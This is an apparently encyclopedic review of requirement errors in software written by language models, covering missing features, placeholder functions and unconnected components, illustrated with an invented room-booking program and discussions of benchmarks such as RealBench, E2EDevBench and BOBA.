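# Requirement errors in software written by large language models: wrong features, missing functions and unconnected components

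## What requirement errors are and how models build programs from a specification

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code, so the model can write programs. Early coding models mostly filled in single functions. Newer ones also take a written description of an entire program and return a folder of files. Sometimes the program runs and responds to clicks but does the wrong things or leaves out some of the functions in the description.

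A *requirement* is one thing the finished program must do or one condition it must meet. A *requirement error* is a failure of generated software to meet a stated requirement, whether or not the code runs. The *specification* is the document that states the requirements, sometimes together with a design. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, describes requirements written as plain sentences (for example, students with unpaid tuition fees cannot register for next semester's courses), filled-in templates, and tests that engineers and domain experts agree on before anyone writes code. A good requirement has only one possible reading, and people can show clearly whether a program meets it.

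A *component* is a part of a program with its own job, such as a module, class or service. Components use each other through *interfaces*, which are the names, inputs and outputs that one part relies on in another. If a web page calls `save(booking)`, the storage component must provide a function named `save` that accepts a booking. The *repository* is all the files in the project. When a specification includes a design, the model must also follow the names and connections in that design. *SWEBOK v4* similarly notes that in human teams, an architect's design choice becomes a requirement for whoever builds one of the parts.

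### Generating a program in one pass or with an agent

In the simplest arrangement, the prompt contains the whole specification and the model writes every file in one reply, without running any code along the way. Each part of the reply depends on the parts before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. For this reason, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, classified each faulty program by the first code in it that was wrong. In a variant of this arrangement, the model writes one file per reply, and each prompt includes the specification.

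A *coding agent* is a language model that writes files, runs commands and reads the results over many steps. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies the tools, instructions and limits. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic agent that reads the requirements document from disk, plans and writes the code, writes tests for that code, runs them, reads the failures and edits. It repeats this until its tests pass and then submits, with a limit of 200 steps.

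The agent in this loop writes both the code and the tests, and it decides when to submit. If it never writes a test for a requirement, the tests won't keep it from submitting a program that doesn't meet that requirement.

### A booking program that goes wrong

The following example is invented. A company wants a program for booking meeting rooms, and its specification has eight requirements:

1. Staff can book a room for a given day, start time and end time.
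2. The program refuses a booking that overlaps another booking of the same room.
3. A booking may last at most two hours.
4. Staff can cancel their own bookings.
5. Staff cannot cancel anyone else's bookings.
6. Bookings survive a restart of the program.
7. A web page shows each room's bookings for a chosen day.
8. A weekly report gives the number of hours booked in each room.

The design has three components. Storage keeps the bookings in a file, the booking rules determine whether a booking may go ahead, and the web page takes requests and shows results. Suppose a model delivers a web page with these addresses and no others:

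```python
PAGES = {
    "/rooms":        list_rooms,
    "/rooms/add":    add_room,
    "/rooms/rename": rename_room,
    "/rooms/photo":  upload_photo,
}
```

All four pages may work perfectly. The result is a catalogue of rooms in which nobody can book anything. This is *functional misalignment*: the program offers a different set of features from the one requested. The term describes the program and implies nothing about the model's goals. (It comes, like "core functionality absence", from Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RealBench*.)

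Suppose a different attempt has the right pages, with this code behind the booking form. Times are hours of the day, and the code omits the import lines.

```python
# rules.py
def overlaps(new, existing):
    return False

def too_long(start, end):
    return end - start >= 2

# storage.py
def save(booking):
    with open("bookings.txt", "a") as f:
        f.write(json.dumps(booking) + "\n")

# web.py
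bookings = []

def book(room, day, start, end):
    new = {"room": room, "day": day, "start": start, "end": end}
    if too_long(start, end) or overlaps(new, bookings):
        return "Refused"
    bookings.append(new)
    return "Booked"
```

The function `overlaps` is a *placeholder*, or stub, meaning code that has the name and shape of a function but does not do its work. It always returns `False`, so two people can book the same room at the same time. Preventing double bookings is a main purpose of a booking program, so this is also *missing core functionality*. That term covers any absent, unfinished or empty function that the program exists to perform.

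`save` is correct, but no other code calls it. The web page keeps its bookings in a list in memory, which is lost when the program restarts. This is an *integration failure*, in which components exist but are unconnected or connected incorrectly. It can cause other requirements to fail. The code for the weekly report might read `bookings.txt` and add up the hours correctly, but the report would still be blank because the program never wrote any bookings to the file. A *cascading failure* occurs when a requirement fails because another part it depends on is missing or broken.

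The mistake in `too_long` is an ordinary bug. The function uses `>=` where it should use `>`, so the program refuses bookings of exactly two hours, which the specification allows. The feature exists, the rest of the program uses it, and deleting one character fixes it. But the bug also leaves the two-hour requirement unmet, so ordinary bugs and requirement errors can overlap. Zeng and colleagues count wrong logic among their unmet requirements, alongside absent features, partial or placeholder code, and failures inherited from another component. A figure for "unmet requirements" can therefore include many ordinary bugs, depending on how the study defines the term.

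An unclear request is different from a requirement error. Suppose one booking ends at ten and another begins at ten. The specification does not define whether they overlap, so a program that refuses the later booking contains no requirement error. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) call a specification ambiguous if it can be read either as requiring a property or as not requiring it. Dou and colleagues labelled such cases "Ambiguous Problem". They found none in two of their three sets of programming problems, and in the hardest set they found them in 0.8% of the tasks.

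Requests from real businesses are usually vaguer than programming exercises. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on deliberately underspecified business requests, with a simulated customer. Agents that covered more of the requirements tended to deliver better work. But even with complete business information, every configuration in the comparison averaged below the benchmark's reference standard, so vagueness explains only some of the bad deliveries.

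### Why code can pass its own tests and still fail the request

Here are two tests that the author of the booking code might plausibly have written:

```python
def test_book():
    assert book("Blue", "Monday", 9, 10) == "Booked"

def test_overlaps_when_room_is_free():
    new = {"room": "Blue", "day": "Monday", "start": 9, "end": 10}
    assert overlaps(new, []) == False
```

Both tests pass. The test of `overlaps` passes on the placeholder because it checks only one case, where `False` is the right answer. A test that booked the same room twice would have exposed the problem.

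Software engineers often distinguish building the thing right, called *verification*, from building the right thing, called *validation*. In Pezzè and Young's terms, verification checks an implementation against a specification, and validation compares a description or a running system with what people need. The room catalogue is strictly a verification failure because the program does not match its written requirements, although it looks like a case of building the wrong thing. It would be a validation failure if the program met all eight requirements but staff turned out to need bookings that repeat every week.

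Pezzè and Young add that "specification" is a role rather than a particular document, which largely explains how an agent's tests can mislead. Suppose an agent turns the specification into a plan but leaves out the weekly report. The plan now plays the role of the specification. The agent writes code to match the plan and tests to match the code, so all three are consistent with one another but not with the customer's document. *Traceability*, a record linking each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, would show an empty row for the weekly report.

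Even tests drawn from the right document can accept a program that lacks the property being tested, which is why Pezzè and Young call testing an "optimistic" technique. Their example is a function that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all would take centuries at a billion tests a second.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much an agent's own tests can overstate the quality of its code. Their agents passed 93.14% of the tests they had written for themselves, but 59.66% of tests adapted from the original human-written projects. Some of that gap may come from the adaptation, since a model had to rewrite each test to fit code with a different structure, but rewriting errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

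### Three ways of judging whether a program meets its requirements

*Hidden tests* are automatic checks that evaluators run on the finished program and that the model cannot see while it works. Evaluators often report the results as *pass@1*, the share of tasks that a model solves completely in a single attempt. Hidden tests are easy to repeat, but they depend on the program's interface. A test that calls `book` will fail on a program that names the equivalent function `reserve`, even if that function works correctly.

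Evaluators have found several ways round this. Some earlier benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) gave the model a code skeleton or the tests in advance. Zeng and colleagues object that real customers supply neither, and a skeleton also gives the model part of the design. They had a separate agent adapt the original tests after the program was complete, with technical barriers to stop it changing the program. *E2Edev* (2025) avoids the naming problem by testing each requirement with several executable scenarios that imitate a user's actions.

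Human graders can see that `reserve` does the same thing as `book` and notice a storage component that no other code calls, but they are slow and don't always agree. Zeng and colleagues had three computer science graduate students mark 546 requirements, across ten agent-built projects, as implemented or not. Each pair of students agreed on 78% to 88% of the requirements.

The remaining method gives the checklist to a language model. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the model receives the code, the test results and the requirements document, and marks each item "implemented" or "not implemented". They chose a yes-or-no mark because earlier research had found it more reliable than a subjective score. The model does this three times, and a requirement counts as implemented only if it is marked that way every time. Requirements with split answers stay in the total, which slightly lowers the completion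 rate. The model's marks matched those of individual students on 76% to 84% of requirements, nearly as often as the students' marks matched each other. However, the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the programs, adapted the tests and was one of the two models that had built the programs. As a judge, it could miss the mistakes it tends to make as a builder, and agreement with three students on ten projects does not rule that out.

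### From single functions to whole repositories

Most early research on errors in generated code looked at one function at a time. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined 557 wrong solutions that six models gave to 164 short Python tasks. Most of these solutions ran without compilation errors, and 19 passed every test supplied with the task. Its error categories included missing steps and "garbage code". One model answered a task with only `pass`, the Python instruction to do nothing.

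*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) classifies 333 faulty functions from three early models into ten patterns. The most common was misinterpretation of the prompt (20.77%), followed by missed corner cases (15.27%). Incomplete generation made up 9.57% and unrequested additions 8.15%. In one such addition, a model that had to return a parser's flags as a line of text sorted them first, and the function failed.

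Dou and colleagues ran a larger study, with seven models and more than a thousand problems. They divided the errors into three main types and twelve sub-types. Syntax errors were the rarest type. Functional bugs, where the code runs but fails its tests, were the most common, and most of these came from misunderstanding or faulty logic.

These studies contain small-scale versions of nearly everything in the booking example except the integration failure. Tambon and colleagues deliberately left out functions that needed other code from the same project, so their sample could not include components that fail to connect. This was reasonable because the prompt did not describe that code. A whole feature could not easily go missing either. The reference solutions to the 164 tasks that Wang and colleagues used average about eleven lines, and each task is roughly one requirement, so an absent feature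 is the same as a wrong answer. GPT-4, the strongest of their six models, got only 18 of the tasks wrong, which left little to study in tasks of that size.

The function-level view also made empty functions look less serious. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) merged earlier classifications into a single scheme. Its "Requirement Deviation" category covers code that runs but departs from the stated request. The scheme lists empty function bodies under "Code Smell", as a maintenance problem alongside unreachable code and useless assignments, even though an empty `overlaps` in the booking program would let rooms be double-booked.

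Researchers then began asking models for complete repositories, and at first they measured success fairly crudely. According to Zeng and colleagues, these studies typically assessed completeness by searching the code for markers such as "TODO", and often treated a program as executable if it ran without crashing. The booking program passes both checks. Later benchmarks used larger projects and assessed each requirement separately. The 50 projects behind Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, E2EDevBench, average about 19 source files and 2,000 lines of code, and the ten in their grading exercise had about 55 requirements each. A program of that size can be missing several features while everything else runs.

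## Manual inspection of generated code: the RealBench study

Someone usually has to read a generated program to find out which features are missing. Li and colleagues did this for RealBench, a benchmark of 61 Python projects. Their examples show clearly what the models left out, but their explanation of why is much less certain, because they never tested it directly and some of their results don't fit it well.

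### What the models received and how people scored the programs

Li and colleagues chose projects published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after December 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Experienced programmers wrote a plain-language description of each project or took one from its documentation. A code-analysis tool then extracted a design from the finished code, and people corrected it.

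The design used UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, and the models received it as structured text. It had two parts. The *package diagram* lists the program's modules, what each makes available to the others, and which modules import which. The far more detailed *class diagram* names every class and method, gives their inputs and outputs, and describes the purpose of each in a sentence or so. Few customers could write a specification this complete, since it describes a program that already exists.

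The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, none newer than May 2025. Each wrote every project in three ways: as a whole program in one reply, file by file, and file by file with retrieval, where the prompt also included any already written files that the new file should import.

The models could not run their code or revise it. The researchers then repeated everything without the class diagrams, bringing the total to 2,196 programs.

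Three of the five metrics concern individual classes, methods and functions. The *completion rate* is the share of these components that the model created, the *execution pass rate* is the share that ran, and the *test pass rate* is the share of tests passed. Each project has about 50 tests, each of which checks a single function, method or class. None runs the whole program as a user would.

The other two metrics are human scores from 0 to 4, one for the requirements and one for the architecture. A tool called DeepWiki described each generated program, and one person corrected the description. Another person compared it with the original requirements and design, so each score depends on one person's judgement.

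### Most components existed, but few tests passed

Li and colleagues summarise their results with the best average on each metric: a completion rate of 91.18%, an execution pass rate of 45.00%, a test pass rate of 19.39% and a requirement score of 2.29 out of 4.

Two of these figures do not match the paper's detailed results. Averaging the four size groups gives a best execution pass rate of about 63% and a best requirement score of about 2.04. The overall pattern still holds with these values, but the larger drop is now between code that runs and code that passes its tests.

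On the largest projects, when GPT-4o wrote the whole program at once, it created 92% of the components, and 81% of the components ran. But the code passed only 13.5% of the tests, and its requirement score was 1.80. A high completion rate is weak evidence that a program does its job, because even a placeholder could score well on the first two measures.

### Program size and the number of connections

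The table shows results by project size, averaged over the six models. A "standalone" function or method uses no other code from the same project.

| Lines of code | Projects | Average files | Standalone functions and methods | Tests passed, whole program | Tests passed, file by file | Requirement score, whole program | Requirement score, file by file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 14 | 2.9 | 71% | 25.5% | 21.8% | 2.60 | 1.43 |
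| 500 to 1,000 | 17 | 6.2 | 37% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 20 | 3.6 | 45% | 16.4% | 23.9% | 2.09 | 2.33 |
| 2,000 or more | 10 | 22.6 | 26% | 5.8% | 13.4% | 1.12 | 1.50 |

Li and colleagues conclude that performance falls as programs grow, from over 40% of tests passed on the smallest projects to under 15% on the largest. The 40% figure reflects the best results on small projects, where the average is much lower. The decline is also uneven, with worse results on projects of 500 to 1,000 lines than on those of 1,000 to 2,000 lines under every generation method.

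The larger of those two groups has fewer files and a higher share of standalone functions. For whole-program generation, the four groups rank in the same order by share of standalone functions, tests passed and requirement score. Four groups are too few to establish much, and the rankings don't match for file-by-file generation. Still, the pattern suggests that the connections between parts of a program may cause more trouble than its length.

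Whole-program generation did slightly better on projects under 1,000 lines, and file-by-file generation did clearly better above that. DeepSeek-V3 changed most on the largest projects, passing 2.21% of tests with whole-program generation and 14.62% with file-by-file generation. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble writing long outputs. They cite Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025), who found in *LongProc* that models of that period made more mistakes towards the end of long answers.

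On average, models passed fewer tests with retrieval (13.67%) than with plain file-by-file generation (16.34%). They often merged the retrieved code and the new code into a single module, contrary to the design. The researchers also had to cut some of the retrieved files to fit the models' input limits, which may have removed code that the new file needed.

In the table's results for the smallest projects, file-by-file generation raised the average completion rate from 66% to 96% but, strangely, lowered the average requirement score from 2.60 to 1.43. The scores of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all fell by more than half, while those of both Qwen models rose slightly. Code written one file at a time may drift from the program's purpose. But such a clean split between models could also come from the grading or from how the researchers assembled the files, so the result doesn't support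 a firm explanation.

### What the programs got wrong

The clearest example of a requirement error is the "Chroma Auditor". The specification called for a tool to check text passages and their accompanying data in a vector database, which programs can search by meaning. The generated program could create and delete collections and clean up orphaned identifiers, but it did not check the passages or their data. This is functional misalignment, as with the room catalogue in the booking example.

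Li and colleagues give no separate case of missing core functionality, but one of their other examples fits. A class called `AutonomousNavigation` has everything the design lists and stores its starting position correctly. It can't navigate, because its methods for calculating a direction, moving, and checking whether it has arrived contain only `pass`.

Models also left out some modules and added others. One design included a function called `directory_to_markdown`, which turns the contents of a folder into a formatted document. The model omitted it and wrote `generate_markdown_structure`, `write_markdown_file` and `parse_arguments`, which Li and colleagues class as needless. Judging by their names, these functions together might do much of what the missing function was meant to do. If so, a user could still get the document, although any test that calls `directory_to_markdown` would fail.

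Other errors lay in the connections. In one project, two files each imported a class from the other:

```python
# quantum_comm.py
from entanglement_manager import EntanglementManager

class QuantumComm:
    ...

# entanglement_manager.py
from quantum_comm import QuantumComm

class EntanglementManager:
    ...
```

When Python loads `quantum_comm.py`, the first line makes it load the other file. That file immediately tries to import `QuantumComm`, which Python has not defined yet, so loading fails. The program cannot start, even though both classes exist and may be correct.

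A less obvious error occurred in a school system whose student registration accepted both web forms and JSON, while its teacher registration accepted only web forms. This mismatch need not cause a crash, and it becomes apparent only when someone compares the two components or sends teacher data as JSON.

Li and colleagues also count failures to meet *non-functional requirements*, which concern qualities such as security rather than features. In one program meant to stop unsafe changes to a database, part of the code ran commands through the operating system's shell in a way that could let an attacker insert their own. It also worked only on Linux and macOS.

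The researchers counted the error messages from the failed tests. Assertion errors, which usually mean that the code ran and gave a wrong result, made up 54.3%. Type errors, which often come from calling a function with the wrong inputs, made up 14.3%. Syntax and indentation errors together made up 9.1%. In one program, the model left out the `return` line of a speed-test function, so the function returned nothing instead of the next serial number.

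These categories overlap. Li and colleagues classify the empty navigation methods as completion errors, but these methods could equally count as absent core functionality. At least one example also looks mistaken. The paper treats `subprocess.check_output(["iwconfig"]).decode()` as an error on the grounds that `check_output` returns text, which has no `decode` function. In standard Python, `check_output` returns bytes by default, so decoding them is correct. Perhaps the test replaced the real command with a stand-in that returned text.

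More seriously, the paper gives no counts for requirement errors. The Chroma Auditor case shows that a model can miss a program's whole purpose even with a detailed design in the prompt, but the case could be typical or rare.

### Do long prompts hide the main goal?

Li and colleagues propose a different cause for each of the two main requirement errors. For functional misalignment, they write that long prompts may contain "too many technical details that hide the main system design goals". For missing core functionality, they write that models "cannot handle complex workflows when requirements need multiple components to work together", which leads to failures in modules that should connect. They hedge only the first explanation, but both are conjectures because no experiment in the study isolates either cause.

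The runs without class diagrams come closest to a test of prompt length. Removing the diagrams made the prompt shorter, so if length alone were the problem, results should have improved. They got much worse. These are averages over the six models and four size groups:

| Measure | Whole program, with class diagrams | Whole program, without | File by file, with class diagrams | File by file, without |
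|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 63.6% | 40.2% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Execution pass rate | 37.4% | 23.0% | 51.6% | 16.5% |
| Test pass rate | 13.7% | 6.3% | 16.3% | 4.1% |
| Requirement score | 1.77 | 0.98 | 1.54 | 0.75 |

(Li and colleagues give the fall in tests passed under file-by-file generation as 16.34% to 3.60%. Their detailed results average 4.11% without the diagrams, which makes little difference.)

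Naming may explain part of this fall. The tests use the class and method names given in the class diagrams, and without the diagrams a model had to guess most of them. Similarly, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid reusing a project's own tests in *E2E-SWE* because such tests can depend on internal details that a correct new version need not copy.

He, Chen and Cao (2026), in *From What to How*, show how often wrong names can make programs fail. They gave seven models the requirements for 30 small Java projects with different amounts of design detail, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. The strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, never succeeded without a design, succeeded in 3% of attempts with class diagrams, and succeeded in 54% with a code skeleton, which contains the real classes and method headings but leaves the core methods empty.

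Many of the failures in that experiment were mismatches with the tests. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a method that the design called `calculateTotalPrice` but named it `calculateTotalArtworkPrice`, so the test could not find it. Even with class diagrams in the prompt, only 88% of the model's method names matched, and one wrong name can make a project fail.

Names can't explain all of RealBench's results, though, because the human requirement score does not depend on them and still fell from 1.77 to 0.98 for whole-program generation. A more likely reason is that the class diagrams also described what each class and method was for, so removing them took away part of the statement of what the program should do, as well as its structure. The experiment therefore changed both the length of the prompt and the information in it. This is evidence against length alone as the cause, but a long prompt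 full of irrelevant detail could still do harm.

In one comparison, He and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They added class diagrams to prompts that already contained the code skeleton, so most of the added material was redundant. The success rate rose for three models, fell for two and stayed the same for two. These changes look like noise around a small effect. However, the projects averaged under 200 lines of code, and their prompts were probably much shorter than those for a large RealBench project.

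Length could matter more in longer prompts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LONGCODEU*, found that models from 2024 became much worse at understanding code beyond about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The RealBench paper does not report prompt lengths, so it is unknown whether any of its prompts were that long. A direct test of length would keep the requirements fixed and vary only the surrounding detail. Later experiments on specifications come closer to this.

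Training data could also explain the Chroma Auditor example. Code for such databases routinely creates and deletes collections, so a model trained on it might produce these operations whatever the length of the prompt. Li and colleagues did not try the same request with a shorter description, so their example does not show which explanation is correct.

### Do models fail when components must work together?

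This explanation has somewhat better evidence. The circular import and the mismatched registration forms are failures of coordination, and the group of projects with the most files and the fewest standalone functions had the worst whole-program results. The retrieval problems are also consistent with it, since models that could see the neighbouring files often merged them with the new one.

But the explanation does not cover the empty bodies in `AutonomousNavigation`. Moving a stored position by some distance takes a few lines of code within one class, so a model that could not coordinate several components should still have been able to write that method. It should also have been able to write the missing `return` in the speed-test function.

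The tests are also poorly suited to this question. A class-level test can fail because the class itself is wrong or because it depends on a broken component. No test follows a task through the whole program, so a program could pass many tests with its components unconnected. To answer the question, Li and colleagues would have needed to compare tasks of similar difficulty that require different numbers of connections, but their size groups differ in many other ways.

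The most important limitation is that the models had no way to find their mistakes. The circular import would have appeared the first time anyone started the program, so a human programmer who made the same mistake in a first draft would be unlikely to deliver it. Running the code would not have exposed every mistake, however. The Chroma Auditor could have run without errors, and an agent would have noticed the missing audits only by comparing the program with the specification.

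### Most failures came after the program started

Another study makes it possible to separate programs that cannot start from those that start and then go wrong. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to recreate 38 established Python projects, each in a single pass without running the code. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both newer than any in RealBench. Each prompt briefly described the application and listed the modules and packages that the tests required.

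The tests use each program from the outside, with about 11 checks of its main functions per project. To see whether the tests could detect real faults, the researchers planted two defects for each project, and the tests caught all 76. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, passing 43.86% of the functional tests on average.

The researchers then examined 446 generated repositories and more than 4,500 test logs, and assigned one main cause to each failed case. In 17.2% of the cases, the program could not be installed or loaded, so testing never began. The other 82.8% failed later, so checking only that a program starts would miss most of these failures. Similarly, wrong results far outnumbered syntax errors in the RealBench error messages.

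It would be a mistake to read the 82.8% as the share of requirement errors. It combines programs whose behaviour did not match the requirements with programs that crashed, froze or ran out of time. The boundaries between the groups also differ from the definitions used here, as Pan and colleagues' own examples make clear:

- **Celery**, a system for running background tasks: the generated code imported something from a module that the model had never written. Pan and colleagues class this as a failure to load, but it is also a missing component.
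- **Markdown**, a text converter: the program escaped HTML tags that it should have left alone. They class this as a requirement mismatch, and it could be an ordinary bug in a feature that otherwise exists.
- **Folium**, a map-making library: the program crashed partly because it lacked a method called `add_to`. They class this as a quality failure, although a missing method can equally be a missing function.

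Some of the programs that could not load and some of those that crashed were therefore missing code. Missing or unconnected code could account for a larger or smaller share of failures than the share labeled "requirement mismatch".

Pan and colleagues also checked how much the list of expected modules mattered. On one project, a library for hiding messages in images, GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the functional tests without the list and 67% with it. Most of the improvement came from using the right module paths and entry points. One project isn't enough for a general estimate, but such a large change is another reason to be cautious about RealBench's results without class diagrams.

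Pan and colleagues tried three simple remedies with GPT-5.2, which passed 41.8% of the functional tests without them. One round of repair based on generated tests lowered the pass rate to 37.7%. Repairing missing dependencies lowered it to 40.2%, and writing a plan first lowered it to 41.2%. They suggest that a repair based on incomplete tests can break behaviour that the tests do not cover. Fixing dependencies could help only with the minority of failures that happened before the program loaded.

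Rewording the request had a larger effect than any of these remedies. A clarified version raised the score to 49.7% and a simple paraphrase raised it to 49.2%, so greater clarity probably wasn't the reason for the gain. A difference of a few points between two prompts, in this study or in RealBench, may therefore come from the wording.

All of these programs had at most one round of repair. In 2026, Ding and colleagues tested models as coding agents on their own benchmark, and the models built between 11.7% and 67.7% of its programs completely.

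## Tracing failures through the records of coding agents

Inspecting a finished program can reveal that a feature is missing, but not why the model left it out. If an agent delivers the booking program without its weekly report, the same code could have resulted from at least three different mistakes. The agent may have left the report out of its plan, or planned it and then forgotten it while fixing something else. It may also have run a few tests near the end, seen them pass, and submitted the program without comparing it with the specification.

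A coding agent's log records, in order, the agent's messages, the commands it ran, their output and every change to the files. An investigator takes one unmet requirement and searches the log for the point where the agent went wrong. Zeng and colleagues group these points into three stages. *Planning* covers how the agent read the requirements and decided what to build, *execution* covers the building itself, and *verification* covers how the agent checked its work before submitting.

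### What the agents left out in E2EDevBench

Zeng and colleagues took the 50 projects in E2EDevBench from PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages, choosing ten from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. A model drafted a requirements document from each project's finished code, averaging about 58 requirements, and people corrected it. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and received the requirements without a design or tests. The best combination of model and workflow met 53.5% of the requirements.

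The researchers then drew 1,000 unmet requirements at random from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs. A model proposed labels for each one and people revised them. The first set of labels describes the delivered code:

| State of the feature | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|
| Absent | 32.4% |
| Incomplete: placeholder | 6.4% |
| Incomplete: missing sub-features or unusual cases | 11.7% |
| Wrong: flawed logic | 17.7% |
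| Wrong: interface or class structure | 10.4% |
| Wrong: output format | 6.0% |
| Blocked by a failure elsewhere | 15.3% |

The agents left a feature out entirely five times as often as they wrote a placeholder for it, so a search for "TODO" or empty functions would miss most of the gaps.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that omission is the main problem and faulty implementation a lesser one. Their figures support this only loosely. Absent and incomplete features make up 50.5% of the total, but wrong features (34.1%) slightly outnumber absent ones. (The paper's prose calls absent features the largest group and puts incomplete ones at 21.7%. Its table gives 18.1%.)

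The second set of labels gives the cause of each failure, according to the log:

| Stage | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| Planning | Misread or oversimplified it | 22.2% |
| Planning | Made an early design choice that ruled it out | 5.6% |
| Execution | Depended on another feature that had failed | 21.0% |
| Execution | Built only the simplest case | 12.5% |
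| Execution | Could not solve the technical problem | 3.2% |
| Execution | Forgot information or planned work | 1.9% |
| Verification | Tested too little to notice the fault | 5.7% |

Planning accounts for 55.8% of the failures, execution for 38.6% and verification for 5.7%. Very few requirements seem to have been too hard for the model. Over three runs of the best workflow, the agents met 796 requirements every time and another 526 only once. A lack of skill is unlikely to fully explain why an agent missed a requirement that it met in another run.

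The 21.0% for cascading failure is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the few technical problems the model could not solve may have blocked many later features, but they do not report which failure blocked which feature. Overlooked components could have blocked later work just as easily as components that were too difficult to write.

### When one agent plans and another writes the code

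The same study compared three ways of dividing the work, all with the same tools. In the first, a single agent wrote the code and the tests, moving back and forth between them. In the second, a developer agent wrote all the code without testing it, and a tester agent then wrote tests from the requirements and fixed what failed. The third added a designer agent, which wrote a detailed design before the developer started. The table shows the share of requirements met:

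| Workflow | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 43.0% | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| Developer, then tester | 53.5% | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| Designer, developer, then tester | 32.8% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

The designer made results much worse with both models. The developer and tester's advantage over the single agent was smaller and depended on the model. They did much better with Pro, but the single agent did slightly better with Flash.

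Zeng and colleagues think that the developer agent had both the design and the requirements document but treated the design as authoritative and paid less attention to the requirements. Any requirement that the designer missed or misread would then be missing or wrong in the code. In Pezzè and Young's terms, the design was serving as the specification. This could plausibly explain such a large drop, but the researchers did not test it. They could have counted how many of the missing features were also absent from the designs, or given the developer a corrected design.

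Their explanation for the single agent's lower average has less support. The agent wrote its first test at about step 12, compared with step 28 for the developer and tester. They believe that frequent switching between coding and debugging made it lose track of the wider task. But forgetting accounts for only 1.9% of the failures in their table. Some forgotten requirements may have been labelled as overlooked, since the two can look much alike.

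The workflows also affect the planning figure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the designer workflow produced about 42% of unmet requirements, so roughly the same share of a random sample would come from that workflow. If flawed designs caused many of those failures, the 55.8% for planning partly reflects a workflow that few people would choose after seeing its results.

*E2Edev*, a separate benchmark from E2EDevBench, reports a more extreme case of requirements getting lost between agents. It contains 46 small web applications, such as calculators and games, with 244 requirements in total. The researchers gave these to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, under six arrangements. One arrangement was a plain prompt, and another was MetaGPT, a framework in which agents act as a software company's product manager, architect and engineer.

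Claude Haiku 4.5 met 48.7% of the requirements with a plain prompt but only 5.4% with MetaGPT. GPT-4o with MetaGPT met none. Four experts reviewed 360 of the generated programs from all six arrangements. They attributed 44% of MetaGPT's failures to inconsistent code (including missing files and syntax errors), 31% to incomplete or inconsistent implementations, and 25% to missing requirements.

The researchers blame poor communication between the agents. The product manager was supposed to restate the user's requirements but repeatedly rewrote or shortened them, so details were lost before coding began. The engineer often ignored the file structure the architect had prescribed, which accounted for over 43% of the inconsistencies. The engineer's prompt also contained more than ten times as much text about using tools as about writing code.

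Poor communication between agents cannot explain every omission, because the plain prompt involved no second agent. The plain prompt and ChatDev, another multi-agent framework, left out the most requirements of the six arrangements. The plain prompt contained all the detailed requirements, while ChatDev's coding agent received only general guidance. The researchers point out that neither arrangement gave the model an explicit analysis of the requirements while it was coding.

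MetaGPT's scores are also too low to represent multi-agent systems in general. With GPT-4o, it passed only about half the tasks in HumanEval, a set of single-function exercises, and nearly 30% of its answers had the wrong function name. The framework evidently caused errors even in small programs.

### Newer models and chains of requests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on changes to existing programs. They took 280 stretches of development history from 140 Python projects and turned each into a chain of 20 requests. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests check the program after every request, but the agent never learns the results.

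On average, the models ended 51% of chains with every hidden test passing. Their first attempts produced 55,545 graded requests, and 4,787 of these (8.6%) introduced a new failure. GPT-5.6 Sol examined the log of each failure, together with the hidden tests and the developers' own solution, and chose one label:

| Label | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Broke behaviour that had worked before | 27.8% |
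| Left part of the request unimplemented | 14.1% |
| Implemented the wrong logic | 10.6% |
| Wrote code that the program never reaches when tested (integration error) | 6.9% |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 4.4% |
| Suspected fault in the benchmark | 33.3% |
| No label | 2.9% |

About one failure in seven was therefore a missed requirement. The integration errors resemble the booking program's unused `save` function. In some of them, the agent wrote correct code but attached it to a function next to the one named in the request.

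The large group of suspected benchmark faults makes these shares uncertain. A reasonable program can fail, for example, because a hidden test is stricter than the request. A second model, Claude Fable 5.1, ran the code again for the 1,733 cases that were suspect or unlabelled. It confirmed a problem with the tests in 795 of them and attributed 743 to the agent, including 171 missed requirements and 184 integration errors. Adding these cases raises missed requirements to 18% of all failures and integration errors from 7% to about 11%.

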